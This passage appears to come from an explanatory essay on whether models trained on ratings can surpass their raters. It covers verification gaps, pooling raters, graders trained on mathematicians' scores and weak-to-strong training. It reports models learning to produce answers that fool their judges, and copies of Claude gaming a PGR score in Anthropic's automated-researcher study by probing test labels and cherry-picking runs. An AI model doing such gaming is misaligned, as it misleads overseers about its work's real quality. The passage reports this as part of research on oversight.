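| 2 | 75% | 57% | 87% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 90% | 84% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 29% | 90% | 87% |

The rater applies the same standards in every round, but retraining removes the obvious mistakes first, so most of the mistakes that remain are ones that fool the rater. The rater accepts 80% of right answers and 90% of convincing wrong ones, so once the obvious mistakes are gone, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 8/9. After twelve rounds, the model is worse than it was at the start. In the long run, retraining on the rater's judgments improves the model only while the rater accepts right answers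 more often than the most convincing wrong ones.

Developers would do best to stop after the second round, but they couldn't tell this from the rater's verdicts, because the share of answers the rater accepts keeps rising. They would need an independent measure to notice the decline.

The example treats all questions alike, but in practice only some have a convincing wrong answer. A model can end up reliably wrong on those questions and reliably right on the rest.

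Experiments with models as judges suggest that convincing mistakes are common. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's mistakes were convincing even though it hadn't been trained against this judge. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models tend to make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones more often carry an early slip through an otherwise consistent argument.

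Song and colleagues also retrained models over several rounds, using the models' own judgements of their answers to school maths problems. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. After retraining, a single attempt was more likely to be right, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to include a right answer. They suspect that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, but newer models may have the same problem, because better models make more convincing mistakes.

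### Checking the answer or redoing the task

One way to judge an answer is to do the task yourself and compare. Judging then depends on the ability to do the task, because a judge who gets the problem wrong will tend to reject the right answer. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the judges often solved the problem themselves first. When they rejected a right answer to a hard problem, about 39% of cases involved a mistake in their own solution. Using a more capable judge hardly helped on hard problems.

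Redoing the task can also mislead a judge who is good at it. Sun and colleagues gave nine AI models solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself, but GPT 5 detected the bad reasoning only 52% of the time, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, detected it 83% of the time. The models often solved the problem, found that the answers matched, and then missed the flaw or justified it. To test whether the right answer was causing these errors, the researchers replaced its internal representation in four open models with that of a wrong answer. This changed more than half of the mistaken verdicts.

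Some of the failures may come from disagreements about grading. One kind of "bad reasoning" was a solution with a missing step, which a teacher might reasonably forgive. The models did worst on these solutions, and people were close to chance on them too, although everyone had seen examples explaining how to grade.

Solving problems and checking solutions can also develop separately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems didn't naturally make them better at checking solutions to the same problems, but training them only to check did make them better at solving.

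People who can't do a task can't judge an answer by working it out themselves. They need another way to check it, and whether one exists depends on the task.

### Which tasks are easier to judge

Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is much harder to do than to check. Solving a large grid can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated digits. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from judging in Sudoku, a similar logic puzzle, and school and contest maths. Gains were smaller for multiplying matrices and for questions that require specialist or everyday knowledge.

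There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, contrary to their explanation of the matrix result. A judge can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results, but has to know this method. A judge also has to be able to carry out the check. When Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four Sudokus, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of them, and filtering its answers through its own judgement raised that by 17 percentage points. A version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing from filtering, even though the rules for checking a grid are simple.

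People can quickly find many mistakes in a program by running it on a few test cases, but finding a hidden security hole may require understanding the whole program. In an experiment reported in *TroVE* (2024), six people read short model-written programs and judged whether each was correct. They were right 77% of the time when the programs used only basic functions. Accuracy rose by 13% to 14% when the programs called purpose-built functions instead, and people also needed about a third less time when those functions were designed for reuse. So how a model presents its work can affect how well people judge it.

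In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between judging answers and producing them is "not universal". One study they cite suggests that language models are often no better at picking the best of their own answers than at producing a good one. In another, models that checked their own code filtered out incorrect programs, but so rigidly that they could also reduce useful variety.

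### Facts

Most people have failed to recall a name and then recognised it immediately in a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models. It distinguishes this factual gap between recall and recognition from the computational gap in puzzles and from an aesthetic gap, where people can recognise great writing they couldn't produce.

To know exactly what each model had seen, researchers in one study taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. During later training on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to confirm the original facts longer than the ability to state them.

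However, a model can confirm a fact and still accept answers that contradict it. When the researchers changed the answer in the training text, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model would be little use for correcting another model that still gave the old answer.

Davidson and colleagues found a large factual gap in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 too. It was right about half the time when they asked it for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they showed it a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and only 12% of the incorrect ones. By the formula above, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

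That seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on trivia questions. Their best model in one family got 41% right, and filtering its own answers added less than a percentage point. The results probably differ partly because Song's models judged their own guesses, while GPT 5.4 judged scores that the researchers had altered. A model's wrong guesses are likely to be ones it finds plausible. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 also had more trouble rejecting the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position in a neighbouring week. The 87% figure is therefore too optimistic for a model that filters its own guesses.

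A human rater who doesn't know a fact has difficulty spotting a plausible falsehood about it, unless they can look it up. Checking a proposed answer against a reference book may be quicker than finding the answer, but the rater is then relying on the book as well as their own knowledge.

### Long arguments

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step in three models' solutions to very hard maths problems, and the models then marked their own steps. All three marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both measures, so the higher score means the models rejected more bad steps than good ones. This is some evidence that they were better at judging steps than at writing them. It doesn't mean they could judge a whole solution reliably, because a longer argument has more places where a mistake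 can be missed.

Outside mathematics, there is little direct evidence. The professionals who graded office work for GDPval needed about a quarter of the time it would have taken to do the work, but they were experts in it. There are reasons to expect that, for anyone else, judging work is only a little easier than doing it. Sun's participants had trouble noticing a missing step even in school maths, and a legal or political argument normally leaves many of its premises unstated. Such an argument can also fail because of a fact it never mentions, and noticing the omission may take much of the knowledge needed to write the argument.

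### A grader trained on people's scores

Proofs in ordinary language are a useful test because experts can grade them but a simple program can't. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier models, trained on rewards for correct final answers, often marked faulty proofs as valid. The researchers thought these models had no generation-verification gap for proofs, so they first set out to create one by training a better grader.

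Mathematicians scored proofs that a model had written for problems from olympiads and similar contests. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader model read a proof, listed any problems it found and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

The grader could still give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also scored a sample of the grader's criticisms, and a second grader learned from those scores to check whether an alleged flaw was real. With its help, the average quality of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader, while the first grader's proof scores stayed equally accurate.

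The first grader then served as a reward model for training the proof-writer. About three quarters of the proof-writer's reward depended on the quality of the proof and the rest on how honestly and accurately it had assessed its own work, so admitting a mistake earned more reward than hiding it.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and convincing wrong answers became a problem again. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times and the second grader check any flaws it reported. It's easier to check whether an alleged flaw is real than to find one. The last two rounds of training used this procedure instead of any new human scores.

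Mathematicians graded the finished model's contest proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. The model had an advantage over Putnam contestants, who have six hours for twelve problems. It could start with 64 proofs of a problem, have each one checked 64 times, and revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

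These results show that a reward learned from people's judgements can improve a model's work well beyond what the best contestants achieve under exam conditions. They don't show that the model surpassed its raters, because the mathematicians who scored the training proofs didn't compete in the contests. With enough time, some of those mathematicians might have solved every problem.

### Proofs that a computer checks

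A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. AlphaProof trained with a proof checker. If the checker works properly, it accepts every valid formal proof and rejects every invalid one, so in the formula above t is 1 and f is 0. Every accepted proof is then right, however rarely the model succeeds.

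Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. A proof checker can discard the failures without anyone reading them. If the rater from the example checked the proofs instead, accepting 80% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, only about one in 3,750 accepted proofs would be valid. Even a person who never made a mistake would need five years of full-time work to read 10,000 proofs at an hour each.

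The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show how valuable such easy and reliable checking is. They also show that, at least in formal mathematics, a model's work can be scored without human raters. But they aren't evidence of how well people can judge work they couldn't do, because no person judged whether the steps were valid. DeepSeekMath-V2 is better evidence on that question because its grader learned from people's scores, although its contest problems were far easier than the hardest theorems AI has proved since.

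People still have to judge whether the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intended, since a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Judging the statement is usually much easier than finding the proof or even following it. A mathematician can read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and let the computer check the thousands of lines of proof.

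## Do many raters together know more than any one of them?

Developers usually train a model on the ratings of many people. About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, for example. If raters make different mistakes, their pooled judgement can be better than the best rater's, and a model trained on it might be too. One premise of the full argument for a ceiling is that a group knows no more than its members, which rules this out.

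### Voting

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and the raters make mistakes independently. If three of them vote, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven raters, the majority is right 92% of the time.

Now suppose the raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those questions involve a common misconception. The average rater still scores 70%.

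| Number of raters voting | All mistakes random | Some mistakes shared | Some mistakes shared: misleading fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | Under 0.1% |

Pooling answers cancels raters' random errors but not the errors they share. In the second case, even an unlimited crowd reaches only 80%, because it is always wrong on the misleading fifth of the questions. Eleven raters do slightly better than 101 because a small group sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck.

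How often raters agree doesn't show which case applies. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second, where raters share a misconception.

### Averaging without a vote

Often only one rater sees each comparison, so the averaging happens in the reward model instead of through a vote. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs in which one answer has a correct calculation and the other has a mistake, and raters pick the correct one 70% of the time. If nothing in the text predicts which raters will miss the mistake, the reward model's loss is lowest when it gives the correct answer a 70% chance of being preferred in every such pair. The correct answer then earns more reward in every pair, including those where the rater chose the other one.

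In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how well a network tolerates random errors in its training labels. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits from 50,000 images, each with only one label, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

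The last result is less surprising given that 7 was still the most common label for images of sevens. About 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 sevens still had the label 7, and the other 4,000 labels were spread over nine wrong digits, at around 440 each. Guan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy doesn't limit the network "provided the teacher's errors are random". If they had relabelled 80% of the sevens as ones, the network would presumably have learned to read sevens as ones.

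Comparisons leave less room for error than digits do, because there is only one wrong choice. Raters have to be right more than half the time on each kind of comparison, and the closer they are to half, the more ratings the model needs. Guan and colleagues suggest judging a label's worth by how much information it carries about the truth. For a rater who is right with probability p, and two equally likely answers, this is

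information = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A label that is certainly correct carries 1 bit of information. A label from a rater who is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits, and one from a rater who is right 60% of the time carries 0.03. Matching the information in one certainly correct label therefore takes about eight labels from the 70% rater, or about 34 from the 60% rater.

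A reward model's average also differs from a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference training combines raters by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A would win a majority vote against either B or C. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons (40% of those against A and all of those against C), while A wins only 60%. Training then favours B, even if A is correct and most raters recognised that.

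### Chess players and their blunders

The best-known experiment on pooling used chess, where results against an opponent measure skill independently. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

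The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from.

Whether the model surpassed the players depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often it plays something other than its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did, blunders included, and it did not surpass them. Close to zero, it nearly always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small number of positions. That fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at different moments, so the others outvote each blunder.

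The third model did not play better than the players it was trained on. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. If so, 1500 players largely share the mistakes they still make, and voting can't remove shared mistakes.

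*Transcendence* studies imitation and leaves RLHF out of its scope. Its model learned from players' moves, not from their judgements of other players' moves. Voting works the same way on judgements, so the result makes it plausible that a model could surpass its raters by pooling their opinions, but doesn't demonstrate this. The researchers also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

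### How often raters agree

Most preference data has no equivalent of a chess rating, so researchers measure how often raters agree. In the Reddit experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with the researchers equally often. The most common choice among three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time.

The five-point gain probably understates the improvement, because the researchers used as the standard agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have agreed with a researcher only that often. Under the same assumption, a single labeler was right about 83% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. Such a majority would be expected to agree with a researcher 79% of the time, which is close to the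 observed 77%.

So the labelers' mistakes could have been mostly random. This evidence is rough, since the figures come from different subsets of the data, and it can't reveal mistakes that labelers and researchers shared. Researchers who talked a comparison over agreed about 95% of the time, but that doesn't prove they were right 95% of the time, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to the others as well as reveal something one person missed.

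Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Leaving out the labelers with the poorest agreement didn't improve the reward model, which makes sense if even a noisy label carries some information.

The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, predicted labelers' choices about as well as other labelers did. Although it had trained only on Reddit posts, it agreed with a labeler on news summaries 66.5% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. It agreed with the majority choice of a group of labelers 80% of the time, while a single labeler did so 74.5% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but one would expect this pattern if the reward model had averaged out some of the labelers' random errors.

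The results were less encouraging in a test on Reddit summaries, where the reward model and a single labeler each agreed with the researchers about 78% of the time, while a vote among at least three labelers agreed with them 84% of the time. The reward model had learned from thousands of labels by many people, but it still agreed with the researchers less often than a few labelers voting together.

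Labelers also agreed less often about the better model's summaries. Two labelers agreed 71% of the time about summaries from the large imitating model, but only 60% of the time about those from the model trained on comparisons, with a wide margin of error. Perhaps the remaining flaws were harder to see, or perhaps the summaries were too similar in quality to rank easily. If the flaws were harder to see, developers would need more raters per comparison as a model improves.

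### Is the disagreement random?

One way to measure random error is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Guan and colleagues studied eye doctors who graded photos of the retina on a five-step scale. A doctor who saw the same photo again gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time, but two different doctors agreed only 55.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement between doctors therefore comes from each doctor's own inconsistency, but the gap suggests that they also apply different standards.

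Pooling ratings doesn't always cancel out raters' inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people who rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be permissive. The scale could explain part of the difference. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, so if most prompts deserve a high rating, random answers pull the average down. Either way, hiring more such raters would not correct the average. The study has no answer key, so it can't show which group was right.

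Working conditions could also produce shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in raters' state during work distort many of their labels in the same way. For example, if everyone gets tired late in a shift and starts choosing whichever answer is quicker to read, a larger workforce will make the same mistake.

Much disagreement between raters reflects differences in taste or interpretation rather than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which at least three people had rated each pair of answers. Raters had diverging preferences on more than 30% of the pairs. Over 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of them in one dataset and 24% in the other. One such pair consisted of a 356-word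 answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift.

Adding more raters can't reveal a correct length for advice about necklaces, only which length more people prefer. Knowing that can help win a group's agreement, but it doesn't make anyone more competent. Standard reward models don't distinguish popular taste from competence. The ones in the study favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

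Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree isn't a good solution. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit summaries. Agreement ranged from a pair where all 22 raters chose the same summary to one where they split 11 to 11. The model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement was clearly the worst, but the most accurate model was trained on a range of agreement levels rather than on the comparisons with the most agreement. Gooding and Mansoor think the summaries in near-unanimous pairs differ in obvious ways, so a reward model learns little from them about finer points of quality.

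### Specialists

Raters may also know different things. Suppose a third of the questions are about medicine, a third about law and a third about programming. Three raters are each right 90% of the time in their own field and half the time in the other two, where they guess, so each scores 63% overall. A majority vote scores 70%, because the two raters guessing can outvote the specialist. Sending each question to its specialist would give 90%.

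If the raters' mistakes are independent, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that rater's chance of being right on that question. Here the specialist's vote gets a weight of 2.2 and a guess gets zero, so the specialist always decides.

A model that imitates people's writing gets something like this weighting automatically. As Cunningham points out, people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist. The weighting makes the model's answers worse on topics where the people who write the most know the least, such as conspiracy theories.

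Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert knew only 10% of the facts, or even 1%, and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing could still answer almost every question correctly, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

In another test, the experts' writing together contained answers that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another which country that place is in. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often appear together. When it was allowed to write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

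These results are also about imitating writers, who choose their topics, whereas raters usually judge whatever comes up in their queue. Unless the developer sends each comparison to someone who knows the subject, a specialist's label counts no more than anyone else's.

### Whom to ask

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, measured how much the choice of rater can affect what an agent learns. They trained agents on comparisons from four simulated raters, each reliable in a different range of situations. When they chose a rater at random for each comparison, an agent learning to make a simulated figure walk scored 259. When they always chose the rater with the most expertise on that comparison, it scored 890. In a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756.

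In the simulation, the researchers knew which rater was the expert. With real people, the developer has to work out who the expert is, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. Some comparisons, perhaps one between a legal answer and a medical one, also fall between the raters' specialties, so no rater is reliable on them.

Professional qualifications, where they exist, help identify the more accurate raters. Otherwise, the classic solution is a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes it as inferring one "gold standard" label from many noisy ones. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's. It then estimates each rater's accuracy from how well they match those answers, gives the more accurate raters more weight, works out the answers again, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

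Guan and colleagues instead trained a network on the retina photos to predict what each of 31 doctors would say, and then to learn how much weight to give each prediction. It gave extra weight to doctors who were about as good as the others but made different mistakes. They tested it against the consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussing their disagreements. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion got 23.8% of the photos wrong, and theirs made fewer errors.

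Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement with other raters can fail when raters share errors. The raters from the start of this section are right 80% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the misleading fifth. An expert who is right 95% of the time on both kinds of question would agree with a large crowd's majority only 77% of the time, because the majority is wrong on every misleading question. An ordinary rater is right 70% of the time overall but agrees with the majority 78% of the time, so judging raters by that agreement would rank the expert slightly below everyone else.

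## Can raters who know less than the model still improve it?

The full argument for a ceiling assumes that a model learns everything relevant from its ratings. This was nearly true of the bowling agents, but it's clearly false of a language model. Before raters see any of its answers, it has already been trained on far more text than any of them has read. If the model already has a skill, the ratings only have to get the model to use it.

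Suppose a pretrained model can answer a medical question like a careful doctor, an anxious forum user or an advertisement for vitamins. Raters with no medical training will probably prefer the doctor's answers because they give reasons and don't sell anything. Preference training then makes doctor-like answers more likely across medical topics, including ones the raters have never heard of. The raters haven't taught the model any medicine, but its answers now use more of the medical knowledge it learned in pretraining.

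But the same ratings would also reward a model that had learned to write whatever these raters find convincing. Burns and colleagues are still hopeful, because a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Imperfect labels might be enough to make the model report this instead of guessing what the raters would say.

### Small models in place of raters

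Researchers can test this with weak-to-strong training. They train a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains only on those labels. To see how well the student could have done, the researchers also train another copy of the same pretrained model on correct labels.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

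PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

The "best possible" score is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. Any PGR above 0 means the student did better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels.

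PGR can mislead when the gap between the supervisor and the copy is small. If the supervisor gets 79% and the copy 80%, a student that gets 81% has a PGR of 200%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5%, mostly because the supervisor and the copy had nearly the same score.

In many of these experiments, the task is to judge something, such as which of two answers is better. A positive PGR then means that the student judges better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. This matters for the ceiling argument because a reward model that judged better than its raters could give high scores to good work that they would have marked down.

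### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues ran the first large experiments of this kind at OpenAI in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
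|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident disagreement |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers |

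For the language tasks, the researchers added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term helped less, and sometimes hurt performance, when the two models were close in size.

In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, so the researchers had each model supervise a slightly larger one. This worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly, but it made little difference on the language tasks and none for reward models.

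The third task, training a reward model, is the closest to preference training and had the worst results. Further pretraining the student on the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preference labels, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the gap remained.

The "correct" labels in this task were people's own choices, so a PGR of 0.1 means the student predicted those choices slightly better than its small supervisor did. The result can't show whether a student would surpass the people. Burns and colleagues also didn't train anything against the reward model, so nobody knows whether even the better students would have stayed accurate under optimisation.

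Newer reward models do better on data like their training data, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other data. Le and colleagues used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to supervise "student" models with 8 billion, using several public datasets of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested each student on datasets it hadn't trained on. They suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student towards quirks of one dataset and away from what it learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for changing its internal representations too much. This often helped a good deal, and in one case it increased the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 percentage points to 4.4. But even with the penalty, one student scored 4.7 points higher than its supervisor on one unfamiliar dataset and 2.6 points lower on another.

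### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that matched the weak labels perfectly would make exactly the supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of 0. In practice, students didn't fit the labels that well. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more than enough capacity to copy them all.

Student models learned their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. When a reward model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

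The researchers also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. The student became much more accurate than the labels when they flipped labels at random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when they built one whose mistakes it could easily reproduce. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so that the student could match the labels by repeating it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding the confidence term raised it to only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

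Random mistakes cancel for the same reason that they cancel when a developer pools many raters. What weak-to-strong training adds is that a systematic mistake can also disappear if the student has trouble representing it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for simple models whose errors are measured as average squared distances. If the student is able to represent the right answer exactly, then

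student's error = supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the average squared distance between its answers and the student's is 2, the student's error is 3. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for a different measure of error, again under certain assumptions.

Those assumptions matter. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent, and therefore copy, their largest mistakes. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle which case applies, though a modest number of correct labels can. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore not get the most accurate student. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak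 to strong generalization* (2025) reports a more pessimistic result. In its statistical model, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer however much data there is, because the pretrained model and the labels are both biased.

### Methods found by Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. In the main task, a model with half a billion parameters supervised a model with 4 billion in picking the better of two chat answers.

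According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five days, running experiments and sharing results on a forum, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97. When the researchers applied it to two other tasks, it reached 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse.

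Several of the methods relied on what the larger model already believed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in their technical account *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe one that starts by asking the untrained student which answer is better, in several different wordings. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Say the student thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, the combined chance that A is better is

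(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

so the training label still leans towards A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 21% and the label leans towards B. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then repeats the estimate with the improved student's opinions. This reached a PGR of 0.78. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), uses a cruder version of the idea. It predicts which questions the student can already answer and uses the student's own labels for those.

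A PGR of 0.97 shows that a very weak supervisor need not hold a student back. But the copies of Claude could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they got back a PGR score calculated from the correct labels. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed their prediction for a single test example and worked out the right label from whether the score rose. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified entries like this last one. Even so, Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become part of the search.

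The search was therefore guided by correct labels, even though the student wasn't trained on them. If people ever have to supervise work they can't judge, they won't have correct labels for computing a PGR. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97, because the researchers could only adjust the methods' settings for those tasks, not redesign the methods. The lead over the human researchers is also smaller on code, where 0.47 is about double the best result from human-tuned methods rather than quadruple.

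Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its normal training system. Wen and colleagues report a gain of only half a point, which could easily be chance. They identify the method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method. They think the gain was so small because Sonnet 4's untrained judgments of which answer was better were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice, and its judgments might have been clearer if it had been allowed to reason first. The second-best method probably failed on code for a similar reason, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were poor on code.

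### Learning from two bad answers

Weak-to-strong studies usually weaken the training data by making the labels worse. Another way is to make the answers worse but keep the comparisons between them mostly right. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this with Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open training recipe. Its original preference data came from large models, with GPT-4o as the judge. They replaced all of it with answers from two small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

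They started from the 8-billion-parameter (8B) Tülu model that had finished instruction tuning but not preference training. It averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, coding and other skills.

| Preferred answers from | That model's own average | Rejected answers from | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
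| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger models | Mixed | 63.0 |

The recipe in the top row matches the original at a fraction of the cost. The next two rows are cleaner evidence because both models in each pair had a lower average score than Tülu. In the third row, the preferred answers came from a model that scored more than 11 points below Tülu, yet Tülu gained 2 points.

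Imitating weak answers doesn't improve a model. In another experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to copy the better answer in each pair of weak answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. From the same starting point, training it to prefer the better answer over the worse one raised its average to 64.5.

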